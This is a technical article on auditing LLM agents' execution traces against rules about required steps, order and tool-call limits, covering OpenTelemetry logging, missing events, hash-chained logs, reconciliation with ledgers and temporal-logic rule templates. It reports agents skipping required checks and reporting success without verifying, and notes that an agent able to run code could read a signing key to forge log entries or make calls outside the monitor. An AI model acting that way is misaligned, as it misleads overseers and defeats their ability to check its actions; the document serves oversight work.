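# Auditing the execution traces of LLM agents for required steps, order and tool-call limits

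## What an execution trace is and what an audit of it asks

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) carries out a task by choosing actions one after another, with at most a partial script. Companies use agents to answer customers, pay refunds, book travel and edit code. Because the model chooses the steps as it goes, two runs of the same task can differ, and nobody can tell from the agent's instructions alone whether a particular run followed the company's rules, such as scanning outgoing mail for personal data or taking payment before shipping. An audit checks the record of the run, called its execution trace, against rules about which steps occur, in what order and how often. A program usually does the checking.

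### The loop and its record

A language model only produces text. The program around it, the agent harness, gives it the user's request and a list of tools, which are ordinary functions such as a database lookup or an email sender. If the model's output contains a request to run a tool, the harness runs it and appends the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. A *tool call* is one request to run a tool, recorded with the function's name, its arguments and its result. Some calls only read data, while *state-changing calls* alter something outside the agent, for example by sending an email, cancelling a booking or paying out money.

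The *execution trace* is the ordered record of everything logged while the agent worked on one task, from the request to the final answer. Usage varies a little. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" are synonyms, and the record includes the model's outputs and reasoning as well as the tool calls and their results. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, work with something leaner. They write step $i$ of a run as

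$$c_i = (n_i, a_i, r_i, i),$$

where $n_i$ is the name of the tool, $a_i$ the arguments and $r_i$ the result, and the trace is the sequence $\tau = \langle c_0, \dots, c_{n-1} \rangle$. The reasoning that the model wrote before each call drops out. This makes rules easier to state, at the price that a rule about the steps can only refer to what the tuples hold. One entry of a trace, in the form in which a rule can refer to it, is an *event*.

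### Final result, single call, whole trace

Most tests of agents check the final result, meaning the agent's last message and the state in which it left the outside world. As Anthropic points out, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation, so a careful grader checks the database. The grader for τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer, compares the final database with the one a correct run would have produced.

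Such a comparison misses an agent that reached the right result by luck. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation and mentions having made it that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. In several runs the agent cancelled without looking up the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the database ends up correct and the run passes, but the agent would also have cancelled for a customer who lied. A run that reaches the right result although the agent skipped a required check is called a *near-miss*.

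How often this happens depends on what one counts. Rabinovich and colleagues counted only missing look-ups before a state-changing call. They found such near-misses in 8–17% of runs with state-changing calls, across six models, on a corrected version of the airline tasks from τ-bench's successor. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) included more kinds of fault, such as false statements to the customer about company policy. It found at least one fault in 27–78% of the successes that τ-bench reported for three models. The verdicts came from an LLM judge (a language model that reads a trace and decides whether the agent followed the rules), so any mistakes it made affect these percentages.

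*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) uses a deterministic program to grade runs. In its 47 simulated cases, an agent helps a patient get care, such as a new walker, and needs the patient's consent before sharing any records. Fourteen recent models made 1,974 runs. Of these, 921 reached every required outcome, but 254 of the 921 (28%) broke a procedural rule on the way, most often by acting without a permission they needed. Claude Opus 5 reached all the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, but did so by a valid route in only 52.5% of them, so the gap doesn't seem limited to older models. All three studies rely on simulated customers or institutions, and the share of successful runs that break a rule could be quite different in real deployments.

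Another kind of test checks each tool call by itself, looking at whether the agent chose the right tool, whether the arguments are well formed and whether the amount is under the cap. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a violation that such a test misses. A purchasing agent may spend at most $100 per purchase without approval, and at most $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each passes the $100 test, but together they come to $270. The example is invented, but the argument doesn't depend on how often such cases occur. A more accurate test of single purchases would still miss the violation, because the daily total depends on all the purchases made that day. The purchasing tool should probably keep a running total, but the test would then use the history of the run and would no longer check a single call by itself.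 Kurady and colleagues answer a similar objection in the same way.

A *trace check* is a test whose verdict depends on the whole trace, not on one call or the final answer alone. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes the general form as a function that takes the sequence of all the system's inputs and outputs and returns a value such as "satisfied", "violated" or "neither yet". "Neither yet" matters for a *runtime* check, which tests a proposed call while the agent is still working. A *post-hoc* check comes after the run has ended, so it doesn't need that value.

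Elkoussy and Perez illustrate the difference with two runs of an agent that answers questions about a body of program code. In one run the agent searches the code, opens a file, searches the text again and answers. In the other it gives the same answer with no tool call at all, out of what the model remembers from training. A grader of answers can't tell the two apart. Three rules about the trace can:

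- a search comes before the answer;
- the agent opened a file;
- everything that the answer names appears in some tool result.

The run with the searches satisfies all three, and the run from memory violates them all. Answering from memory is harmless if the code hasn't changed since the model learned it, but if it has, the answer may be wrong with no sign of the error.

### Where the idea comes from

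Auditing execution traces relies mostly on existing techniques, as Kurady and colleagues acknowledge. Organisations keep audit logs, records of who did what in a computer system, so that someone can reconstruct events later. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, automates the reading of such records. A monitoring program observes another program's events and tests them against a precisely stated property. Engineers use it for safety-critical systems. Conformance checking applies a similar test to office work. An algorithm compares the log from a company's business software with a model of how, for example, an insurance claim should be processed, and reports where the two differ. Elkoussy and Perez take their rule language from this tradition, in particular from DECLARE, a 2007 framework that describes a process by its constraints and allows anything they don't forbid.

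This looser style suits agents better than it suits business processes. The designer of a business process typically decides in advance which step follows which, when the process ends and who does what, whereas an agent's workflow leaves some of these decisions to the language model at run time (*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, 2026). A check that required one exact sequence of calls would therefore reject many good runs.

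The other difference is that traditional monitors assume events with a clear meaning, while much of what an agent produces is free text. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a service rule that the agent must greet the customer warmly. Before a monitor can apply logic to this rule, a person or program has to decide whether a given sentence was a warm greeting.

### Required steps, order and limits

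Trace checks mostly test three kinds of rule. A *required-step rule* requires that a given step happen at least once. Anthropic gives an illustrative test that requires a refund agent to make three calls: one to verify the customer's identity, one to process a refund of at most $100 and one to send a confirmation.

Agents seem to break such rules often. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn procedural manuals into trace checks, with a logic solver to catch inconsistencies, and then ran six models on 285 tasks, five times each. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 76% failed because a call the check needed was absent from the trace. Their definition can count a call with the wrong arguments as absent, so not all of these failures are skipped calls. The 76% also includes order rules that failed because one of the calls to be ordered was never made.

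An *order rule* constrains which event comes before which. Alamdari and colleagues give the example "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed." Anthropic's refund test, as written, contains no such rule. It lists the identity check and the refund but does not state that the check must come first, so an agent that paid the refund before verifying the customer would satisfy the list.

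A common order rule for agents is to plan, then execute, then verify, and the last step is easy to skip. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) examines a run in which an airline customer with seven reservations asked for help with double bookings. The agent cancelled the two reservations she picked and reported success without reloading her bookings to confirm the cancellations. The benchmark gave the run a perfect score because the database was correct. AgentPex, the paper's auditing tool, gave it 85 out of 100 and listed the missing re-check among the faults. The re-check is sensible because tools can fail silently. But a trace check has only as much authority as the rule it applies, and it is unclear whether the agent broke a rule here, since the requirement came from a plan that a language model had predicted for this task, not from the airline's policy.

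A *limit rule* caps the number of calls the agent makes, the number of turns in the conversation or the amount of money paid out. Anthropic's refund test allows ten turns. Vasudevan and colleagues stop a run after 150 actions, not counting calls to the agent's memory tool, so that an agent can't succeed by trying everything. A prohibition is a limit of zero. In one task from Anand and colleagues, the request is for a monitor that the company has in stock, and a trace fails if the agent creates a purchase order for it.

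People write all three kinds of rules in ordinary sentences, and someone must translate them into a formal language before a program can test them. This translation can introduce many errors, even in a very small case.

### A refund in nine entries

In an invented run, a customer asks an online shop to refund order 17. The shop's agent handles the request, which includes emailing the customer. The tool `scan_pii` searches a text for personally identifiable information (PII). A timeout means the harness received no reply within the time allowed. Entries 1 to 8 are tool calls.

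| No. | Entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `write_plan` | a plan for the task |
| 2 | `get_order(17)` | the details of the order |
| 3 | `scan_pii(draft A)` | clean |
| 4 | `edit_draft` | draft A becomes draft B, with a phone number added |
| 5 | `send_email(draft B)` | sent |
| 6 | `issue_refund(17)` | timeout |
| 7 | `issue_refund(17)` | ok |
| 8 | `check_refund(17)` | "refunded" |
| 9 | final answer | the agent's closing message |

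The shop has three rules for its agent, in the loose words in which a manager might write them down:

- The agent must scan outgoing mail for personal data.
- The agent must plan, execute, then verify.
- The agent may make at most 7 tool calls.

The final result looks fine because the shop's system lists order 17 as refunded and the email has gone out. Each call, taken by itself, is one a refund agent might reasonably make. The audit has to determine whether the run complied with the rules.

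## How a run is recorded, and whether the record is complete

In a real deployment, several programs each write part of a run's record, and a storage system collects the parts. Some parts may never arrive, even if the record reads like one observer's complete account, as the nine entries of the refund run do. Before applying the shop's rules, an auditor needs to know which program wrote each entry and what may be missing.

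### Who writes an entry

For entry 5, the email, the model writes only the text of its request to call `send_email`. When the harness runs the tool, it records the tool's name and the time. If the developers built the harness on a ready-made framework, the framework's code often does this recording. The call may also pass through a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools or models that logs the traffic. The mail server then sends the message and adds a line to its own log.

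One email can therefore leave four records, which prove different things. The model's text shows only that the model output a request. The harness's entry shows that the harness sent a call and what the call returned. The mail server's log entry is better evidence that the email was sent, provided the agent has no access to that log.

A gateway's log can be incomplete. Wang (2026), writing in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* for a company that sells a gateway, warns that planning, retrieval and tools inside the application never pass through one. In the refund run, `edit_draft` could well be a function inside the harness. The gateway's log would then show the scan followed directly by the email, with no record that the text changed in between.

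### The OpenTelemetry format

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines how programs report monitoring data, provides the nearest thing to a common format. Its basic record is the *span*, which describes one operation with a name, a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. The April 2026 text of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for tool calls, `execute_tool`, which can hold the tool's name, an identifier for the call, an error type, the arguments and the result.

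The arguments and the result are "opt-in", so a program records them only if someone turns them on. OpenTelemetry also advises against recording the model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are large and often contain sensitive data. If the shop installed this kind of logging with the default settings, its record would look like the middle column below.

| Entry | Default record | Added by switching on arguments and results |
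|---|---|---|
| 3 | `execute_tool scan_pii` | draft A; "clean" |
| 4 | `execute_tool edit_draft` | draft A; draft B |
| 5 | `execute_tool send_email` | draft B; "sent" |
| 6 | `execute_tool issue_refund`, error `timeout` | order 17 |
| 7 | `execute_tool issue_refund` | order 17; "ok" |

An auditor can use the default record to count calls and to see that some scan came before the email, but not to find out that the agent scanned draft A and sent draft B. The record also omits the scanner's finding, so a scan that found a phone number and a scan that found nothing would leave the same span. It does include the timeout, because the conventions require an error type whenever an operation ends in an error.

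The format is also still changing. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to their own repository, and the old page, *Generative AI semantic conventions*, is now just a notice of the move. According to Wang, the new repository had the status "Development" and no official release on 21 August 2026. Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider and that version 1.41 required the name of an `execute_tool` span to include the tool's name, which the April text only recommended.

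Older logging libraries aren't supposed to switch to the new names by default, so two agents in the same company may record the same fact under different names. An audit program that searches for only one name will find nothing in some runs, and someone could easily conclude that the agent skipped a step. It seems sensible to store the format version with each trace and retest the audit program whenever the version changes.

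### Joining entries into one task

Every span carries its trace's ID and usually the ID of the span that caused it. A program can use these IDs to rebuild the run as a tree, with an `invoke_agent` span at the top and the model calls and tool calls below it. If the agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets its own `invoke_agent` span, and its tool calls belong under that span.

Within a single process, the framework can pass the identifier along. If the sub-agent runs on another server, the caller has to send the identifier with the request, and the receiving program has to use it. The same applies to tools reached through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The conventions describe how to pass the identifier across that boundary, but Wang points out that they don't guarantee every implementation does so.

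OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include a conversation identifier, which can connect several requests from the same customer. A logging library is required to supply it only when it is available. Developers who manage conversation history in their own code may add the identifier but are not required to.

### How events go missing

The simplest reason a tool call is missing from a trace is that nobody wrote the code to record it. OpenTelemetry notes that applications often run tools directly, and encourages developers to add logging by hand where automatic logging doesn't cover them. A tool added without this logging can work correctly and leave no spans. Crashes also lose events. Logging libraries typically send a span to storage after the operation has ended, so if the process dies during `issue_refund`, the refund may go through without being recorded.

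Sampling drops runs on purpose. To save storage, a company may keep only a fraction of its traces. Suppose the shop keeps one in ten at random, and in five runs this month the agent paid a refund without checking who the customer was. The chance that the auditor gets to see even one of them is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41.$$

A random tenth of traces is enough to estimate how often agents break a rule, but it can't show that no agent broke it. If each service samples independently, parts of a single trace can also be missing. OpenTelemetry allows for a function that uploads the full text of the model's inputs and outputs to separate storage even when the trace isn't sampled, but logging libraries don't have to support it.

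Truncation and redaction keep an entry but remove some of its content. Logging libraries may shorten long messages, and storage systems often limit field size. If the phone number is at the end of draft B, a shortened copy may not contain it. Redaction removes sensitive fields deliberately. Wang describes a setting that strips inputs and outputs from exported spans, leaving only structural data such as durations and model names.

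When a rule concerns personal data, the auditor needs the text that the company least wants to store. A possible compromise is to store a fingerprint of each draft (a short code computed from the text) instead of the draft itself. If the fingerprints of the scanned and sent drafts differ, the agent sent something other than what it scanned. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, with separate access rights, and putting a reference to it on the span. Its April text still listed a common format for these references as future work.

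A trace entry can be complete and still not show everything the tool call did. Many agents have a tool that runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. If the agent runs `python notify.py` and the script emails 200 customers, the trace contains one tool call. Logging the call's arguments adds only the name of the file. To find out what happened, the auditor needs the script as it was when it ran, or a log from the mail server.

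Finally, an agent may act in ways that are not recorded. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run and logs its decision on each one. It does this by modifying the software the agent uses to communicate with the model. They state that it offers no defence against calls made outside that software. An agent with network access that can write and run its own code may well be able to make such calls.

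### What a missing event does to the verdict

Suppose the shop's agent had delegated the email to a sub-agent, which made the calls in entries 3 to 5, and the sub-agent's spans had a different trace identifier. An auditor who opened the refund's trace would find only five tool calls, entries 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the run skipped the required scan and stayed within the limit of 7 calls, when the two agents made 8 in total. This assumes that repeated calls and a sub-agent's calls both count towards the limit, which the rule would have to specify.

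The two errors point in opposite directions for a simple reason. Let $\tau$ be everything that happened and $\tau'$ the recorded part, with some events missing and none invented. If $N_a$ is the number of events of kind $a$, then

$$N_a(\tau') \le N_a(\tau).$$

If the record satisfies a required-step rule, $N_a \ge 1$, then so did the run. If the record fails the rule, the run may still have satisfied it, because the required event may be missing from the record. For a limit rule, $N_a \le L$, a failure is conclusive because adding the missing events can only raise the count, but a pass may be false. The same holds for prohibitions, where $L = 0$.

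An incomplete record can make an order rule raise a false alarm or miss a real violation. Suppose a rule requires a scan before every email. If the scan ran but wasn't recorded, the audit reports a violation that didn't happen. If the email was sent but wasn't recorded, the rule passes even if no scan ran, because the record contains no email to check.

The false passes are probably the more harmful kind. A false alarm about a missing scan gives someone a reason to investigate, and the lost entry may turn up. A false pass on a limit gives nobody a reason to look. (Misreading an entry that is present is a separate problem, and it arises mostly when a language model does the reading.)

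### Gaps the auditor knows about, and logs that disagree

It helps the auditor to know where the gaps are, for instance from serial numbers that skip from 2 to 4. *Monitoring Compliance Policies over Incomplete and Disagreeing Logs* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2012) examines how to test rules on logs with gaps and on several logs that contradict each other. The paper cites a textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene, whose three-valued logic lets a test deal with a gap by adding "unknown" to true and false. A statement joined by "or" is true if any part is true, and unknown if no part is true but at least one is unknown. A statement joined by "and" is false if any part is false.

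With a gap in place of entry 3, the statement "entry 1 is a scan, or entry 2 is a scan, or entry 3 is a scan", and so on to entry 9, has eight false parts and one unknown part. The verdict is therefore "unknown", where an ordinary check would report a failure. Limits work in a similar way. If the record contains $k$ calls, at most $g$ more are missing and the limit is $L$, the verdict is

$$\begin{cases}\text{violated} & \text{if } k > L,\\ \text{satisfied} & \text{if } k+g \le L,\\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

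Seven recorded calls and one gap leave the shop's limit of 7 undecided. With eight recorded calls, the gaps no longer matter.

Two logs of the same event can disagree. The harness logged entry 6 as a timeout, but the payment system may have logged a completed refund. An ordinary check uses whichever log it reads and doesn't report the conflict. Adding a fourth value for "the logs conflict" records the disagreement, so a person can decide which log to trust for each kind of event. For events involving money, that should presumably be the payment system's log.

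A verdict of "unknown" may be accurate, but it doesn't tell the auditor what to do next. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* presents an algorithm that checks as much of a policy as the current log allows and returns the rest as a smaller policy, to be checked when more information arrives. Its rule language can express the clauses on disclosing patient data in the privacy rule of HIPAA, a US health-care law. If the scanner's result were missing from the refund run, the remaining policy might only require a person to look up whether the scan of draft A came back clean.

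*Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that looks for missing events that would make a trace compliant, and reports compliance on condition that those events occurred. This gives the auditor a list of events to search for. The method does not show that they are likely to have occurred, because an agent that skipped a required scan leaves the same trace as one whose scan was not recorded.

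### Making changes to the log detectable

Serial numbers reveal an accidental gap, but someone who deletes an entry on purpose can renumber the rest. A *tamper-evident* log makes such changes detectable afterwards, though it doesn't prevent them. The usual construction has three parts.

It starts with a hash function, a procedure that computes a short fingerprint from any piece of data. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a *hash chain* the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

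$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(d_i \,\|\, h_{i-1}),$$

where $d_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $\|$ means that the two pieces are joined together. Suppose an employee wants to conceal the phone number and replaces draft B with draft A in entry 5. Now $h_5$ doesn't match the content. If the employee corrects $h_5$, then $h_6$ doesn't match, and so on to the end of the log. Removing an entry from the middle or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

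An employee could recompute every fingerprint from entry 5 onwards, and the chain alone would not reveal it. The logging program therefore also signs the entries with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signatures. Without the private key, the employee can't sign the altered version. Yuan and colleagues combine both methods in Aegis, which uses a SHA-256 chain and a separate signing key for each agent under the Ed25519 signature scheme. Their experiments measure how well Aegis blocks attacks, how often it stops harmless calls and how much delay it adds. None of the experiments involved altering the log, so the case for the audit layer depends on the known properties of hashes and signatures and on the code being correct.

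The signing key has to be inaccessible to the agent. If the logging code runs in the same process as the agent's tools, and the agent can execute code there, the agent may be able to read the key and sign false entries. An auditor also can't tell from the chain or the signatures whether entries were removed from the end of the log, because the remaining entries, such as 1 to 5, still form a valid chain with valid signatures.

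The third part is therefore separate storage. The harness sends each entry, or at least the newest fingerprint, to a system that accepts additions but no changes, and for which the agent has no password. The auditor compares the last fingerprint there with the last one in the log. Who should run this system depends on whom the auditor distrusts. *Evidence of Log Integrity in Policy based Security Monitoring* (2014) points out that an organisation may alter its own logs to avoid a fine. A second server in the same company offers little protection against that.

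If all three parts work, the auditor knows that the entries are the ones the logging program wrote, in their original order. But an entry may have been false when it was written. If a faulty harness records "clean" for a scan that never ran, the chain preserves that false entry. An event that no program recorded also leaves no break in the chain. The Aegis log holds decisions about calls, so an "allow" doesn't by itself show that the call succeeded.

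### Comparing the trace with an independent record

To find false or missing entries, an auditor needs a second record from a system that the agent doesn't control. Accountants call the comparison *reconciliation*. Entries 6 and 7 of the refund run, the timeout and the repeated request, show why it is needed. The payment system's ledger could contain any of the following:

- one refund at the time of entry 6, which means that the first request got through, only the reply got lost, and the payment system recognised the second request as a repeat;
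- one refund at the time of entry 7, which means that the first request never took effect;
- two refunds, which means that the shop paid twice.

The trace is consistent with all three possibilities, and only the ledger can show which one happened. Even entry 8 doesn't distinguish between them, because an order that the shop has refunded twice may also have the status "refunded".

A good way to match the two records is to send the tool call's identifier to the payment system with the request, so that both records contain it. OpenTelemetry recommends recording this identifier where it is available. The order number would also work, but it is one of the arguments, and OpenTelemetry leaves arguments out by default. Matching by time is unreliable when the two requests are seconds apart and the two computers' clocks differ.

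The auditor should compare the trace and the ledger in both directions, checking that each effect recorded in the trace occurred and that each payment in the ledger has a matching trace entry. The second check can find events that no program wrote into the trace, which a hash chain can't do. It would catch the script that sends 200 emails under one entry, as long as the mail server keeps a log.

Checking the trace against a second record works only for actions that another system also records. A refund is recorded elsewhere, but a plan or an edit to a draft probably isn't. The scan may be logged separately if a separate service runs it, but not if it is a function inside the harness. The second record also has to be independent of the agent. If the agent's account can write to the ledger directly, a match between ledger and trace proves much less.

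Comparing everything can take a lot of work. *Evidence of Log Integrity in Policy based Security Monitoring* proposes a method that takes less work, for companies that rent computing from a cloud provider. The cloud services supply a small amount of additional evidence about the company's systems, and an auditor uses it to verify the company's logs at random points. A similar method might work for agents, with the payment or mail provider supplying the evidence. Random checks are good at finding widespread falsification but are likely to miss a single altered entry.

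### Logging duties in the EU

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. Under Article 19, the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

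These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the part of the Act that contains all three articles. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

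The shop's refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, so none of this would apply to it. Article 12 sets out minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. For other high-risk systems, such as an agent that screens job applicants, it doesn't mention tool arguments, sub-agents, hash chains or comparison with outside records. A log in OpenTelemetry's default format might satisfy Article 12 and still be useless for checking which draft the agent scanned. The Omnibus provides for guidelines from the European Commission on applying Articles 12 and 26, and these may be more specific.

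A company that logs more than the minimum also has to consider privacy law. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that EU data protection law still applies to personal data that companies process under the Act. Storing every draft in full would make the scan rule easier to audit, but the shop would need a legal basis for keeping the phone number in draft B.

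## Writing rules that a program can check against a finished trace

A program can't test "execute, then verify" until someone has defined exactly what it means, even if the record of the refund run is complete and accurate. The language the rule is written in limits which violations the program can find.

### Searching for tool names

The simplest checker is a short script. A sample in Google Cloud's developer documentation page *Evaluate Gen AI agents* returns the fraction of required tools whose names appear in a trace. With `scan_pii` and `check_refund` as the required tools, the refund run scores 1. Without entry 8, it would score 0.5.

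The script may be all the shop needs for a rule such as "the agent must look up the order". But like Anthropic's refund test, it doesn't check the sequence of steps. It also can't handle conditions, so if the shop wants a check only after a refund, the script still marks down every run in which no refund was due.

The shop could write a separate function for each rule, as many companies presumably do. But two programmers may differ in how they handle awkward cases, such as a repeated call or a run that ends early, and nobody can tell without reading the code. A formal language sets one way to handle these cases for all rules.

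### Linear temporal logic over finite traces

A common choice is linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define it over a sequence of events, where each event is the set of facts that are true at that moment. Any fact outside the set counts as false. *Labelling* is the work of deciding which of the facts named in a rule are true at each event. For the refund run the tool names and the error field are enough:

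$$\{\text{plan}\},\ \{\text{lookup}\},\ \{\text{scan}\},\ \{\text{edit}\},\ \{\text{email}\},\ \{\text{refund},\text{timeout}\},\ \{\text{refund}\},\ \{\text{check}\},\ \{\text{answer}\}$$

Here "refund" means the agent requested a refund, whether or not the payment went through. Formulas combine such facts using "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "if … then" ($\to$) and four operators about time. In the table, $\varphi$ and $\psi$ stand for any formulas.

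| Formula | Name | True at event $i$ if | At the last event |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ | next | an event $i+1$ exists and $\varphi$ is true there | false |
| $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ | eventually | $\varphi$ is true at $i$ or at some later event | same as $\varphi$ |
| $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ | always | $\varphi$ is true at $i$ and at every later event | same as $\varphi$ |
| $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ | until | $\psi$ is true at $i$ or some later event, and $\varphi$ is true at every event from $i$ up to that one | same as $\psi$ |

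A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first event. In the refund run, $\mathsf{F}\,\text{check}$ is true at events 1 to 8 and false at event 9, because no check remains. $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{timeout}$ is false at events 1 to 6 and true from event 7 onwards.

Suppose the shop wants a note in the customer's file immediately after each email, $\mathsf{G}(\text{email} \to \mathsf{X}\,\text{note})$. A run that ends with an email fails this rule, because $\mathsf{X}$ ("next") requires a next event. LTLf also has a "weak next", which is true at the last event whatever formula it applies to. The same run passes if the rule uses weak next, so the shop has to decide which it means. The last event also makes $\neg\mathsf{X}\,\text{note}$ differ from $\mathsf{X}\,\neg\text{note}$, since $\mathsf{X}\,\text{note}$ and $\mathsf{X}\,\neg\text{note}$ are both false there.

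Ordinary LTL uses the same symbols for sequences that never end. Computer scientists introduced it to specify concurrent programs, and many textbook formulas assume a system that keeps running. In ordinary LTL, $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true infinitely many times, and $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ becomes true at some point and stays true. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, both formulas mean only that $\varphi$ is true at the last event. The refund run violates $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,\text{check}$ because it ends with an answer. Anyone who copies a rule from the older literature should therefore check what it means on a finite trace. A formula with a condition between the two operators, such as $\mathsf{G}(\text{refund} \to \mathsf{F}\,\text{check})$, keeps a useful meaning.

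LTLf can't express some rules, such as one requiring a trace to have an even number of events. De Giacomo and Vardi propose a richer logic, LDLf, that can express this rule without making the main reasoning problems harder in the worst case, but an auditor will rarely need it. A more relevant limit is that a formula refers only to what happened in the run. The shop can't use one to require that the agent always be *able* to hand the case to a human, because a trace doesn't show the options the agent didn't take.

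### The Declare templates

In *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP*, Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues (2024) note that analysts of business processes rarely use unrestricted LTLf and mostly pick from the fixed patterns of Declare, a constraint-based framework from process analysis. Each pattern, or template, is a formula with blanks for the activities. The table shows five templates. It uses "weak until", $\varphi\,\mathsf{W}\,\psi$, which is true if $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ is true or if $\varphi$ holds until the end of the trace.

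| Template | Formula | Plain reading | Verdict on the refund run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence(scan) | $\mathsf{F}\,\text{scan}$ | A scan occurs at least once. | pass (entry 3) |
| Absence(timeout) | $\neg\mathsf{F}\,\text{timeout}$ | No timeout occurs. | fail (entry 6) |
| Response(refund, check) | $\mathsf{G}(\text{refund} \to \mathsf{F}\,\text{check})$ | A check follows every refund request. | pass (entry 8 follows 6 and 7) |
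| Precedence(scan, email) | $\neg\text{email}\,\mathsf{W}\,\text{scan}$ | No email goes out before the first scan. | pass (entry 3 precedes 5) |
| Succession(scan, email) | Response(scan, email) $\wedge$ Precedence(scan, email) | An email follows every scan, and no email goes out before the first scan. | pass |

Succession is probably too strict for the shop's "scan, then email" rule, though it seems like the natural way to write it. If the scanner found a phone number and the agent therefore sent nothing, the run would fail under succession because no email followed the scan, but it would pass under precedence.

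Precedence is quite weak, because after one scan the agent may send any number of emails. Declare has stricter variants. *Alternate* precedence requires a new scan before each email, and *chain* precedence requires the scan to come directly before the email. The refund run violates chain precedence because the edit in entry 4 comes between the scan and the email. The rule catches the real problem here, but only because it rejects any step between the two. It would also reject a run in which the agent scanned the final text, looked up the customer's address and then sent the email.

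*Alternate response*, written $\mathsf{G}(\text{refund} \to \mathsf{X}(\neg\text{refund}\,\mathsf{U}\,\text{check}))$, requires a check after each refund request and before the next one. The run fails this rule at entry 6 because the agent reacted to the timeout by requesting the refund again without checking whether the first request had gone through. The plain Response rule accepts the run because the check in entry 8 counts for both requests.

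The templates assume that exactly one activity occurs at each event, but the labels on an agent's trace may not fit that assumption. For example, someone might label a successful `issue_refund` as both "refund" and "check" because its result confirms the payment. Since "eventually" includes the present event, every successful refund would then satisfy Response(refund, check) on its own. To require a check at a later event, the shop can write $\mathsf{G}(\text{refund} \to \mathsf{X}\mathsf{F}\,\text{check})$.

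*From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) explains that a complete Declare specification joins all its constraints with "and". It also describes Branched Declare, in which a blank can hold several alternatives, so either a scan or an employee review could come before the email.

If a company has no written rules, a program can look for some in past traces. Chiariello and colleagues describe *query checking*, which fills the blank in a rule template with different activities and keeps the versions that hold in a large enough share of the log. Its weakness for agents is that the results describe what they usually do, so if they usually skip the scan, it won't find a rule that requires it.

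### Rules with variables

None of the templates in the table can tell draft A from draft B. The shop means something more specific, namely that for every message $x$ that the agent sends, a scan of that same $x$ came first:

$$\forall x \in \text{Sent}:\quad \neg\text{email}(x)\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{scan}(x).$$

The symbol $\forall$ means "for every", and Sent is the list of texts that the agent emailed. Elkoussy and Perez check such rules in AgentLTL by collecting the values from the trace, substituting each for $x$ in the formula, and testing each result. In the refund run, Sent contains only draft B, so the formula becomes $\neg\text{email}(B)\,\mathsf{W}\,\text{scan}(B)$. It fails because the agent emailed B in entry 5 and never scanned it, and the scan of A no longer satisfies the rule.

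Checking a rule this way requires one copy of the formula per value, and the numbers multiply if the rule has several variables. With 20 messages and 5 recipients, a rule about every pair of message and recipient needs 100 copies, which is still little work for a computer.

The contents of the list matter more. If Sent is empty, the rule passes because there is nothing to test. The rule also can't detect an email that the agent should have sent but didn't, because the list contains only emails the agent sent. To find missing emails, the shop would need a list from another source, such as the orders the customer named in the request.

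The program must also decide whether the logged message matches the scanned text. If the mail tool adds a signature before it logs the message, the two texts differ, and an exact comparison reports a violation in every run. The shop might compare the texts before the tool adds the signature, or log an identifier for each draft. If the log leaves out the arguments of tool calls, as OpenTelemetry's default settings do, nobody can check this rule.

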